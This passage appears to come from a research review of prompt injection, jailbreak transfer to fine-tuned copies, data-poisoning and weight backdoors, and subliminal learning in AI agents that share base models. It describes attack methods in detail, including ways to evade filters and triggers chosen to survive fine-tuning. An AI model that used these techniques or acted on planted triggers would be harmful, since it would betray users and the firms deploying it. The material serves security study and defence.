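Permissions can stop an attack completely if the harm requires a tool the agent doesn't have, but they don't help when the harmful act is something the agent is supposed to do. NemoClaw's restrictions, for example, can't keep a false number out of an email draft. They may still help more in practice than the table suggests, because Wei and colleagues intercepted all outgoing actions in every framework. Giving tools unusual names is weaker protection than restricting them. In one version of ChatInject, the attacker imitated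 the start of a tool call but referred only to "certain tools", and success on Qwen-3 still rose from 54.8% to 69.4%.

Strict control of tool use can matter more for security than the choice of model. *SecureGARD* (2026), an architectural defence that applies explicit rules while the agent runs, recorded no successful attacks on AgentDojo with any of five models. The choice of model still greatly affected how much useful work the agent completed.

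The agent sees the attacker's text only if the shop's search returns the blender listing. Bazinska and colleagues put each attack straight into the model's input, so their scores don't account for this step. The attack's success also depends on where the text appears. All five models that Wei and colleagues tested in OpenClaw were easier to attack through a skill file than through a web page. For GPT-5.1, the success rates were 90% through a skill file and 60% through a web page. A shop that pastes sellers' text into its own instructions to the agent would probably make the attack stronger.

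Input filters can stop attacks, but they often keep the agent from finishing the user's task. Chang and colleagues tested two detectors, and both lowered the success rate of every kind of attack, but they removed the whole tool result whenever they flagged something. Deleting forged markers by rule disrupts the agent less but is easier to evade. Randomly changing 10% of the characters in the markers defeats a filter that looks for exact matches, and the altered attacks still succeed more often than plain injections.

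Attackers have also got past filters in commercial products. *pikit* (2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email evade the product's prompt-injection classifiers and make Copilot leak files without the user clicking anything. In *pikit*'s own test on a coding agent, several layers of prevention together cut the attack success rate by 71.8% in relative terms, which would reduce a 50% rate to about 14%.

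A filter on the output can block a dangerous command or an unknown email address. It would probably miss the blender attack, because a recommendation for the wrong blender looks like any other recommendation. If a firm also uses its own base model as the filter, like the judge in b3, an attacker with access to that model can practise against both the model and the filter.

Human approval can stop an attack if the person sees the harmful step and recognises it as harmful. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested coding assistants with approval switched off, partly because many developers work that way. They note that approval isn't a complete defence, since some flaws let commands run before the confirmation box appears, and an agent can write a harmful script that the user later runs.

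### Rehearsing against an imitation

An attacker who knows which base model a shop's assistant uses can build an imitation of the whole assistant and practise attacks on it. He rents or downloads the model, writes a plausible system prompt and adds some tools. If he downloads the model, not even its developer can see him practising.

*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works. Rule files tell a coding agent how to write code for a project, and developers often download them from strangers. The researchers hid text in such a file to make the agent replace a well-known software package with one the attacker controls.

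To save computation, they had a language model act as the coding agent on practice tasks during the search instead of running a full agent. Another copy of the model analyzed why drafts of the attack had failed and rewrote them, and the best drafts went into the next round. A draft scored well if the malicious package appeared anywhere in the simulated agent's work, even if it wasn't in the final code. This gave the attacker more feedback than scoring only the final code.

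After 20 rounds, the researchers tested the best text on new tasks with five models in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. On average, the agent imported the malicious package in 79.29% of the tasks where it would normally have imported the real one. The malicious package ran in 67.68% of the tasks where the code also ran properly without an attack. With a standard hand-written injection, the rates were 14.99% and 11.35%.

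These averages are for attackers who rehearsed with the same model and framework as the target. Wang and colleagues report that the attack remained effective when either was different. They switched off manual confirmation throughout, so the rates don't apply to a developer who checks every step.

GCG, the gradient-based search from the previous section, never exceeded 22.5% for any combination of model and package, even with the victim model's own weights. Its strings attracted some of the model's attention but formed no meaningful instruction. A readable instruction worked much better in a long input full of rules and tool descriptions.

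Even with the right model, the attacker has to guess the system prompt, the tools, the filters and what the user will ask for. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition with 41 scenarios in which contestants had much less to guess. They could read the conversation so far and knew the exact action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to discover details such as tool names and email identifiers separately, so the organisers treat their results as an upper bound.

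The attacker may be able to get some of these details from the product itself. b3 uses two of its ten products to test whether a user can extract the system prompt or the list of tools. Some of what he learns in rehearsal also doesn't depend much on the set-up. Wei and colleagues compared three web pages that looked the same but phrased the attack differently, and found that Sonnet 4.6 checked commands against other sources but accepted plain statements. Three pages are too few to establish a rule, but an attacker could find a habit like this on a rented copy of the model and try to exploit it in every product that uses the model.

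### Flaws found in several firms' products

The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that the security researcher Ari Marzouk had found more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools over six months. He called them IDEsaster, after the integrated development environment (IDE), the editor programmers work in. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Marzouk said that "multiple universal attack chains" worked on every AI editor he tested.

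Marzouk blamed the editors rather than the base models, so this is weaker evidence for shared model weaknesses than it sounds. The editors' makers had treated old features as safe because they had been there for years, and hadn't considered what an AI agent could do with them. The products shared the design of their underlying software, so a firm could switch to a different model and still have the problem.

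Liu and colleagues came closer to testing the model's role. They hid the same 314 attack texts in rule files and tried them on Cursor and GitHub Copilot, using Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. Both editors read rule files as instructions and could run commands without asking, so they shared design features as well as models. The attacks also worked with models from two developers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a similar result by Maloyan and colleagues, who found success rates of 50–80% across model families in Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor.

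Isolating the effect of the base model would require checking which of the 314 texts succeeded against each editor, because overall success rates don't show whether the same texts succeeded against different editors. If two editors running Claude shared more of these successful texts than one editor running Claude and another running Gemini, the shared model would be the likely reason.

Two studies from 2026 describe attacks in which the model hardly matters. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026) tested malicious updates to hooks, which are commands that an agent's software runs automatically at certain events. It covered seven agent products and frameworks, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Changing the model made no difference to the success rate in Codex CLI and very little in Claude Code and OpenClaw. The differences between products came mainly from how they registered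 hooks, granted permissions and isolated the commands.

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) found a similar result for malicious updates to tools. The attack worked in all 28 combinations of seven frameworks and four models, with success rates between 80% and 100%. The harmful operation was part of the tool's code, so the model only had to use the tool normally. A comparison attack that tried to persuade the model to take an extra step had success rates from 0% to 100% across the same combinations.

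The similar flaws in the browser agents Comet and Opera Neon are harder to classify, because they could come from the way both products pass web pages to a model rather than from the model itself. To find the cause, someone would have to test the same page on both browsers, and then on one browser with a different model.

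## What fine-tuned copies inherit from their base model

Many firms modify a base model before using it. The second kitchen shop might download an open model, train it further on its own catalogue and keep the new weights private. An attacker can't download those weights, but he can download the original model and attack that instead.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning starts from the released weights and adjusts them to make the firm's example answers more likely. The adjustment is usually small compared with the earlier training. *One Leak Away* fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters in about 45 minutes on eight GPUs, or six GPU-hours. *ProFLingo* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that training all the Llama 2 models from scratch took about 3.3 million GPU-hours, on an older chip. Some firms change even less by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original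 weights and trains a small add-on. In *One Leak Away*, the add-on amounted to about 0.06% of the model's parameters.

The blender example shows why this helps an attacker. Suppose the public base model scores a listing as a − 1, where a is the stress on durability. The shop's fine-tuned copy scores it as 0.95a + 0.31b − 1, because training on the catalogue added a small weight for expert quotes, b. A seller who practises on the base model puts her whole change of 2 into durability. Her listing scores 1 on the base and 0.9 on the copy, so the attack works almost as well on the copy. These numbers are invented, and it would take experiments to find how much less effective a real attack would be.

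### Attacks built on the public base

*One Leak Away* assumes an attacker who has the base model's weights and knows that the target is a fine-tuned copy, but who doesn't know the firm's training data or settings and never queries the target. The assumption that the attacker knows the base model is fairly realistic. The paper points out that some companies name the open model behind their product, and it cites work that inferred a model's origin from its answers with over 90% accuracy.

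The researchers fine-tuned eight released chat models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Baichuan families, each separately on five public datasets. Two datasets contained general instructions, two coding tasks and one school mathematics. The researchers then built jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests. A jailbreak counted as a success only if it worked on both the model it was built on and the fine-tuned copy, and success rates are out of all 100 requests. The table gives the average over the five copies of each base model.

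| Base model | GCG, built on the base | GCG, built on the copy itself | GCG, built on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna | New attack, built on the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 47.4% | 40.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4% | 29.6% | 0.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 34.8% | 1.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2% | 43.8% | 19.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 17.8% | 48.4% | 9.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 59.0% | 2.8% | 86.2% |
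| Gemma 7B | 24.4% | 65.0% | 9.8% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 39.6% | 70.2% | 21.8% | 85.6% |

With GCG, the search method that Zou and colleagues introduced, an attacker who had only the base model's weights succeeded between a third and a little over half as often as one who had the fine-tuned copy's weights. The rates were low partly because GCG often failed on the base itself. On Llama 2 7B, it jailbroke the base for 45% of requests and both models for 24.4%, so roughly 54% of the jailbreaks that worked on the base also worked on the copy. Across the eight bases, that share ranged from about 36% to 56%.

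The strings built on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna worked 40.2% of the time on copies of Llama 2 7B, but only 0.6% of the time on copies of the larger Llama 2 13B. The 13B copies are harder to attack in general, but not by nearly enough to explain that gap. Having the same developer and name evidently made little difference without the same weights.

The new attack in the last column, Probe-Guided Projection, uses the base model's representations to predict which jailbreaks will carry over to fine-tuned copies, and steers the search towards those. The researchers trained the predictor on four copies and attacked the fifth. Between about 67% and 89% of the jailbreaks that worked on a base model also worked on its copies. Probe-Guided Projection beat GCG even when GCG had access to the copy's own weights.

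This stronger attack also depended less on using the copy's own base model. Jailbreaks built on the matching base usually worked best, but those built on an unrelated base often still succeeded more than 60% of the time. A private copy is therefore most vulnerable to attacks built on its own base, but a capable attacker could also use another open model.

Ordinary changes to the copy made little difference to the attack's success rate. It stayed within a few points of normal when the researchers used LoRA, compressed the weights to lower precision or watermarked the output. Further training on human preferences lowered it by 5 to 13 points. The attack also succeeded 52% to 64% of the time on two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, but the researchers fine-tuned these only with LoRA, which leaves the base weights unchanged.

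In the test most relevant to rival firms, jailbreaks built on one fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 7B had moderate success on the four other copies. An attacker who obtains one firm's private model could therefore use it to build jailbreaks against a competitor's model with the same base.

### Where the inherited weakness sits

The simple linear classifiers that predict transfer from a base model's representations worked even when the unseen copy was fine-tuned on mathematics and the copies in the classifiers' training data were not. In Llama 2 7B, the predictions became reliable from about the 15th layer on. *One Leak Away* suggests that harmless fine-tuning preserves the safety-related part of the representation, and that the jailbreaks that still work afterwards are those that move a prompt's representation out of that part.

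Accurately predicting which jailbreaks will transfer doesn't prove that the signal behind the prediction causes transfer. Two classifiers more flexible than the linear one predicted transfer more accurately (82.7% and 80.5%, against 77.4%), but attacks guided by them succeeded only 3% and 2% of the time, compared with 69% for the linear classifier's attack. Evidently a classifier can detect signs of a transferable jailbreak that don't help to make one. Varying how strongly the search followed the transfer signal gives somewhat better evidence. Success rose from 56% with a weak signal to 66% with a strong one. This is consistent with the signal being part of the cause, though most of the attack's success must have other sources, mainly its ability to jailbreak the base model.

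The paper's experiments can't establish its claim that models learn the weakness in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses general text. All eight "pretrained" models were finished chat models whose developers had already given them safety training, so the copies may have inherited a flaw in that safety training. Telling the two explanations apart would require several chat models that different teams had trained from the same raw base.

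### Whether a copy is easier to attack than its base

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training. According to the title of a 2023 paper by Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, cited in *One Leak Away*, LoRA fine-tuning "efficiently undoes safety training" in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. If a firm did this to its own copy, even by accident, the copy would keep the base model's weaknesses and refuse fewer requests than the base model does.

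The fine-tuned copies in *One Leak Away* still refused nearly all harmful requests that came without a jailbreak, and copies of the two Llama 2 models refused every one. The copies were also hardly easier to jailbreak than their base models. The GCG attack, run with a copy's own weights, succeeded 47.4% of the time on copies of Llama 2 7B and 45% on the base, and the largest difference for any of the eight models was under 6 percentage points. The researchers trained each copy with only one pass through harmless data. Heavier training, or data with harmful examples, could have a much larger effect.

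### Defences against attacks from the base

The researchers tested several existing defences against their new attack. A filter for unnatural-looking text blocked none of the jailbreaks, because they read like normal language. Reminding the model of its safety rules lowered the attack's success rate on copies of Llama 2 7B from 69.6% to 64.8%. Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data had a similar effect on those copies and a larger one on Gemma, where the success rate fell from 67.2% to 51.6%. The best of the existing methods, which retrains the model's representations to interrupt harmful answers, left success rates between 48% and 67%.

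The paper's own defence, PGP-Guard, left them between 16% and 34%. Before fine-tuning as usual, the firm secretly re-codes the base model's weights. It shuffles the units inside some layers and rescales parts of others in ways that cancel out, so the re-coded model gives the same answers as the original. Accuracy on school mathematics didn't fall, and the share of valid Python code on one coding task fell only from 83.1% to 80.0%. An attacker who guessed at the secret code ten times did only slightly better than one who ignored it.

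It is not obvious why this works. The re-coded model still computes the same function, so by Gupta and colleagues' proof it is exactly as vulnerable to any text as the original. Any protection must therefore arise during fine-tuning, which changes the re-coded model differently from the original. Shuffling the units shouldn't cause this difference, since training treats them all alike, so the cause is presumably the rescaling. Running the same jailbreaks on a re-coded copy before and after fine-tuning would show whether this is right. Until someone runs this test, a firm would be unwise to rely on the defence against an attacker who knows about it.

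### Ownership tests as independent evidence

Some researchers design prompts to survive fine-tuning so that a developer who releases a model under a licence can check whether an online service secretly runs on a copy of it. In one method, called fingerprinting, the developer optimises a prompt until the original model gives a strange answer, then sends the prompt to the service. If the service gives the same answer, it may be running on a copy. Fingerprinting is in effect a harmless transfer attack, used to find out which model the target came from.

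Jin and colleagues put meaningless prefixes before common-sense questions to make a model answer incorrectly, for example by saying that the sun rises in the north. They found such prefixes much more likely to work on fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B than on unrelated models. They deliberately removed meaning from the prefixes because readable hints can also mislead unrelated models, which makes them an unreliable sign of ancestry. An attacker would benefit from that wider reach.

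TRAP, another method from 2024, uses a suffix that makes the original model give one chosen answer. According to the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), other models give incoherent or varying answers. TRAP did badly in a later comparison in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). It recognised 59.6% of the fine-tuned copies of Llama 3 8B, but it also flagged 50.0% of the fine-tuned models from other bases.

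Hu and colleagues' own method uses about 300 prompts. Each one makes the base model slightly prefer one word over another, and the test counts how many of these preferences the suspect model has too:

agreement = matching preferences / number of prompts

A suspect model counts as a copy if its agreement exceeds μ + z × σ, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for models known to be unrelated, and z sets how strict the test is. For example, if unrelated models agree on 50% of the prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and z is 3, the threshold is 59%. A copy that has kept 65% of the preferences exceeds it by 6 points.

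The researchers tested 463 fine-tuned and 230 compressed models derived from five base models. Most of the tested models were popular downloads made by other people. The test relied only on the models' answers. It correctly identified between 86.7% and 96.1% of the fine-tuned copies of each base, and between 81.2% and 98.4% of the compressed ones. It wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated models.

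These figures are shares of models recognised. The share of individual prompts that survive could be much lower, as the invented example shows, and an attacker with a single exploit can't average over 300. Still, the results are good evidence of inheritance, because they come from hundreds of real derivatives and don't involve safety training. Making a model prefer one word over another is also closer than a jailbreak to what the blender seller wants.

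Most of the copies that the test missed performed much worse than their base models. Missed copies of Mistral 7B, for instance, scored around 20% lower than the original on general benchmarks. Enough training can apparently erase what a copy inherits, but a firm would rarely want to sell the resulting model.

Someone who had the 300 prompts and their word pairs could deliberately train a copy to reverse the preferences and escape detection completely, but someone who knew only the general idea almost always failed. A firm that wants to train an inherited weakness out of its copy has the same difficulty, because it must first know which inputs exploit that weakness.

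Merging, which blends the weights of several models, can dilute the inheritance further. *SRAF* (2025) warns that a fingerprint fitted to one model and one question becomes fragile under fine-tuning, merging or pruning (deleting some of the weights). It instead optimises the prompt on the base and several altered versions together, which an attacker could also do. *SELF* (2025) compares weights instead of using prompts, and recognised 97.9% of related models in a collection of 65 at a 1% false-alarm rate. It and the methods it was compared with all missed a merged model that contained only a little of the base. An exploit built on a base probably won't work on a model whose weights retain so little of it.

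### Shared training data as a second line of descent

The results so far suggest that a firm should worry about anyone else who can study its base model. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a weakness that seems to depend on the fine-tuning data rather than the base model. Their denial-of-service attack makes a model produce an extremely long answer, which ties up the provider's hardware and slows the service for everyone else.

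They built the prompts on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Then they tried the finished prompts on three groups of models:

- Four larger Llama models, with 70 or 405 billion parameters, gave answers of under 800 tokens.
- R1 itself and several Qwen models fine-tuned on R1's outputs often went past 4,096 tokens.
- Four unrelated models, including Gemini 2.0, mostly stayed under 800.

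Li and colleagues conclude that the weakness probably came from fine-tuning rather than from the Llama family. That is plausible, since training on R1's outputs teaches a model to reason at length before it answers, and this attack exploits long reasoning. But models trained on R1's outputs also write more in response to ordinary questions, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with the attack. A comparison with harmless prompts would show how much.

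The experiment also doesn't contradict *One Leak Away*. A model with 70 billion parameters can't have the same starting weights as one with 8 billion, so the larger Llamas shared only a name and a design with the 8B model. None of the targets was the plain 8B Llama or another firm's copy of it. In *One Leak Away*, too, the GCG strings that worked on copies of Llama 2 7B failed on copies of the 13B version.

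A weakness probably passes to models that share the stage of training that produced it. If it was already in the released weights, it can reach every model derived from them. A weakness that came from a fine-tuning dataset can also reach models built on quite different bases, including through distillation. To separate these two sources properly, a researcher would fine-tune two base models on each of two datasets, build attacks on one of the four resulting models, and try them on the other three.

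Two kitchen shops could use agents with different base models that still share a flaw because both shops fine-tuned them on the same free set of customer-service conversations. A list of each shop's model supplier would not reveal this. The shops would have to compare their training data, which competitors rarely show each other.

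## Flaws planted before firms receive the model

The attackers in the previous sections looked for unintended weaknesses. An attacker can also plant a weakness in the model before any firm receives it. This attacker doesn't have to search for an input that works, having already chosen one.

Suppose someone trains a shopping model to recommend any product whose listing contains a certain meaningless part number, then publishes the model for free. Both kitchen shops download it and test it on thousands of real listings. They find nothing wrong, because none of the listings contains the number. A seller who knows the number adds it to her blender's listing, and both shops' assistants recommend the blender.

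Researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor and call the input that activates it a trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input rather than a strange piece of text, so a filter that looks for suspicious words would not detect it.

An attacker can plant a flaw in two main ways. The first is to poison the training data by putting documents on the web and waiting for developers to collect them. This requires no access to any developer, and the same documents can end up in several developers' models. The second is to alter a model's weights, either by publishing a modified version or by breaking into the system where a company stores them. This gives the attacker much more control but affects only the firms that use the altered copy.

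### The 250-document study

Earlier studies of data poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. On this assumption, larger models should be harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

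The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, and was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in a prompt. The researchers also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of data. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

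They measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the training data.

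Two smaller experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the trigger made a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

Gibberish is a nuisance rather than a serious attack. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without first turning the model into an assistant. They didn't test whether the backdoor survives that training, and in the German experiment more clean training slowly weakened it. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, so needing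 only 250 may help less than it seems.

### Poisoned documents that hijack an agent

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful behaviour and tracked it through later training. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Then they used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server, which the attacker could change at any time without changing the model.

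They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker wouldn't have to send the agent anything. The table gives the share of prompts for which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

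| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The rates look high because they count the best of 32 attempts. An agent that produced the command in only 8% of attempts on every prompt would score about 93%. Still, an attacker may get many attempts if a company's staff use the agent every day. The backdoor was well hidden. Without the trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their benchmark scores after pretraining were within one point of an unpoisoned model's.

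Poisoned documents that stated the rule as a fact, for example in an invented software manual, produced the 92.7% rate, while those that showed example conversations produced only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations later overwrite a pattern learned from conversations, but don't correct a false belief about what a situation requires.

This attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish one. Poisoning 0.1% of the data took about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500, ten times as many as in the earlier study, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts. The evidence therefore doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to hijack an agent. But success rose steadily with model size, and commercial models are much larger than 4 billion parameters. Nobody has shown publicly whether the trend continues that far.

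The three models in this experiment shared no weights, yet the same documents gave all of them the same backdoor. Two rival developers who collected the same poisoned pages could in principle release base models with the same trigger, and a firm that switched from one to the other would still be exposed. The experiment used one source of web text and one training recipe, so it doesn't show how often this would happen between developers that filter their data differently.

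### Altered weights and the customer's own training

An attacker who controls a model's weights can plant a backdoor without any training. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that a technique called Lazarus does this by changing fewer than ten rarely used neurons. In one demonstration, a change of date made the agent download and run the attacker's code.

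Firms often fine-tune the models they download, which might remove a backdoor planted earlier. Researchers have studied whether backdoors survive fine-tuning since at least 2020, when Kurita, Michel and Neubig published *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models*. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that some backdoors survived safety training.

A first-order calculation, much like the one for transfer, shows what survival depends on. The backdoor loss is low when the trigger reliably produces the planted behaviour. Let g_B be the gradient of this loss with respect to the model's weights, g_C the gradient of the firm's loss on its own clean data, and η the size of one training step. Then

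backdoor loss after the step ≈ backdoor loss before − η × (g_B · g_C)

The firm's own training strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in similar directions, and gradually removes it if they point in opposite directions.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, used this idea to choose triggers that are more likely to survive fine-tuning. Their method, P-Trojan, searches for trigger words whose gradient aligns with that of a normal task, here judging whether a film review is positive. On the smallest model, an ordinary trigger's gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the task's, and the trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning on the same task. The optimised trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%.

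The researchers then trained the models further on coding and mathematics. P-Trojan still worked 99% to 100% of the time on three models with up to 1.5 billion parameters when the new training data included film reviews to preserve the old skill. Without the reviews, the rate on the largest of the three fell to 67%. A shop that wants a kitchen assistant has little reason to keep training on film reviews, so the lower figure is probably more relevant. BadEdit, an older method that edits weights directly, also lasted well but was much weaker from the start. Its success rate on the largest model, with the reviews included, went from 53% to 52%.

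Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor in three coding models so that a certain comment in a program would make the agent upload a file of passwords. Then they trained the models further, as an unsuspecting customer might, first by fine-tuning them on clean examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for solving tasks. They also tested PersistBD, a method that trains the backdoor further before release to make it stronger and bring its gradient closer to that of normal fine-tuning.

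| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | PersistBD, after fine-tuning | PersistBD, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoors had all worked 100% of the time before the customer's training. Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. Each rate comes from 100 test cases, so one percentage point is one case. PersistBD's final rate on the 7-billion-parameter model was 42% instead of 76% when the trigger comment appeared at the first possible point in the agent's work.

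Anyone who compared the largest model with its backdoored version would easily have noticed a problem. The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a standard set of software problems, while the backdoored version that the customer received solved only 6.7%. The attack was therefore less stealthy than the backdoor's survival rate suggests, although a more careful attacker might do less damage to the model's performance.

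In *MetaBackdoor*, a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on news classification. The model's accuracy on that task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a clean model, so a firm's own accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

Companies with well-known products build on weights from elsewhere. Zhan and colleagues mention Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor built on the open model Kimi K2.5, only as an example of this practice. A useful experiment for competing firms would be to give one backdoored model to ten simulated customers, have each train it on different data, and count how many of the resulting agents still respond to the trigger. An average success rate for one customer's training can't show how many customers would share the flaw.

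### Subliminal learning

A firm's model can also pick up unwanted behaviour from training data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 as subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed everything except numbers from its answers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student then answered "cat" more often when asked for its favourite animal. This happened mainly when the teacher and student started from the same base model.

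The usual explanation is again a first-order one. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small amount d, and the student still has the starting weights. Let the matrix J describe how the outputs for some input change with the weights. The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by about Jd. One small training step to reduce that difference moves the student's weights by η × JᵀJd, and its progress in the teacher's direction is

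d · (η × JᵀJd) = η × |Jd|²

This can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, and normally moves it a little closer in every respect, including the trait. If the student starts from other weights, the difference in outputs no longer corresponds to d, and the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation assumes that the trait is in the teacher's weights, so it applies only loosely to a teacher that was merely told to love cats. It also doesn't determine how much of the trait the student acquires.

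In practice, the amount of transfer varies a lot. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 number sequences per dataset and found that the effect depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small add-on. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead. With LoRA, a preference for cats transferred best with a smaller add-on and a preference for eagles with a larger one, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. The researchers also found no effect in Llama 3.1.

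The effect also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, not far above the 8.9% baseline. For other animals, switching off the add-on only where the model processed the word "Qwen" in its prompt removed most of the effect, so the word acted somewhat like a trigger.

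The evidence supports Nief and colleagues' conclusion that subliminal learning is fragile, but a small firm may well meet the conditions for it. Small firms often train with LoRA to save money, and may use the same system prompt in training and in their products. If the second kitchen shop fine-tunes its assistant on text generated by another copy of the same base model, the assistant could inherit that copy's preferences, and searching the text for brand names wouldn't reveal them. Sharing a base model would then be a risk even for firms that never exchange weights. It is still unknown whether a preference for a particular blender would pass this way, and strongly enough to change what customers buy.

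### What has turned up so far

The known cases from public model repositories are mostly ordinary malware. In March 2026, someone uploaded a file disguised as a Qwen2 model to Hugging Face, a widely used repository. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* reports that loading the file could give an attacker control of the computer. The site's scanners missed the malicious code because it was inside a type of archive they couldn't read. A researcher reported the file three days after the upload, and it was gone soon afterwards. The security blog Hive Security describes two earlier malicious uploads that also got past a scanner by using an unusual file format.

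These files attacked whoever opened them, regardless of what the model had learned. A related weakness is in the chat template, a small program that arranges each conversation before the model reads it. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor in the template without changing the weights or training data. A firm that downloads the model but writes its own template would avoid this backdoor.

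There has been at least one public upload with behaviour planted in the model itself. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* says this has "already happened in the wild", citing PoisonGPT, which gave false information but otherwise looked like the real model. But PoisonGPT was a demonstration, and AISLE sells protection against such models. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus either. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Exabeam's security chief, Kevin Kirkwood, says the "sleeper agent" framing "gets ahead of the evidence". No backdoor is publicly known to have reached many firms' agents through a major base model.

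That is only moderately reassuring, because a well-made backdoor is hard to find. Microsoft (2026) published research in February towards a scanner for open models, but Help Net Security quotes one of the company's researchers as saying that no scan can prove a model safe. One existing detector caught 99% of the inputs that contained P-Trojan's trigger, but it also flagged 10% of harmless ones. The most reliable check for an edit like Lazarus is to compare the weights with the developer's original, since fine-tuning changes many weights slightly and the edit changes a few by a large amount. The comparison wouldn't reveal a backdoor planted through poisoned training data, because the developer's original would contain it too.

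## Attacks within and across model families

Suppose one kitchen shop's assistant runs on Claude and the other's runs on Qwen. The blender seller's text may still work on both, even though the models share no weights and come from different developers, who would be counted as independent suppliers. Much of the evidence on how often this happens comes from public competitions, where people try to hijack agents by hand and the organisers then replay the successful attacks on other models.

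### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

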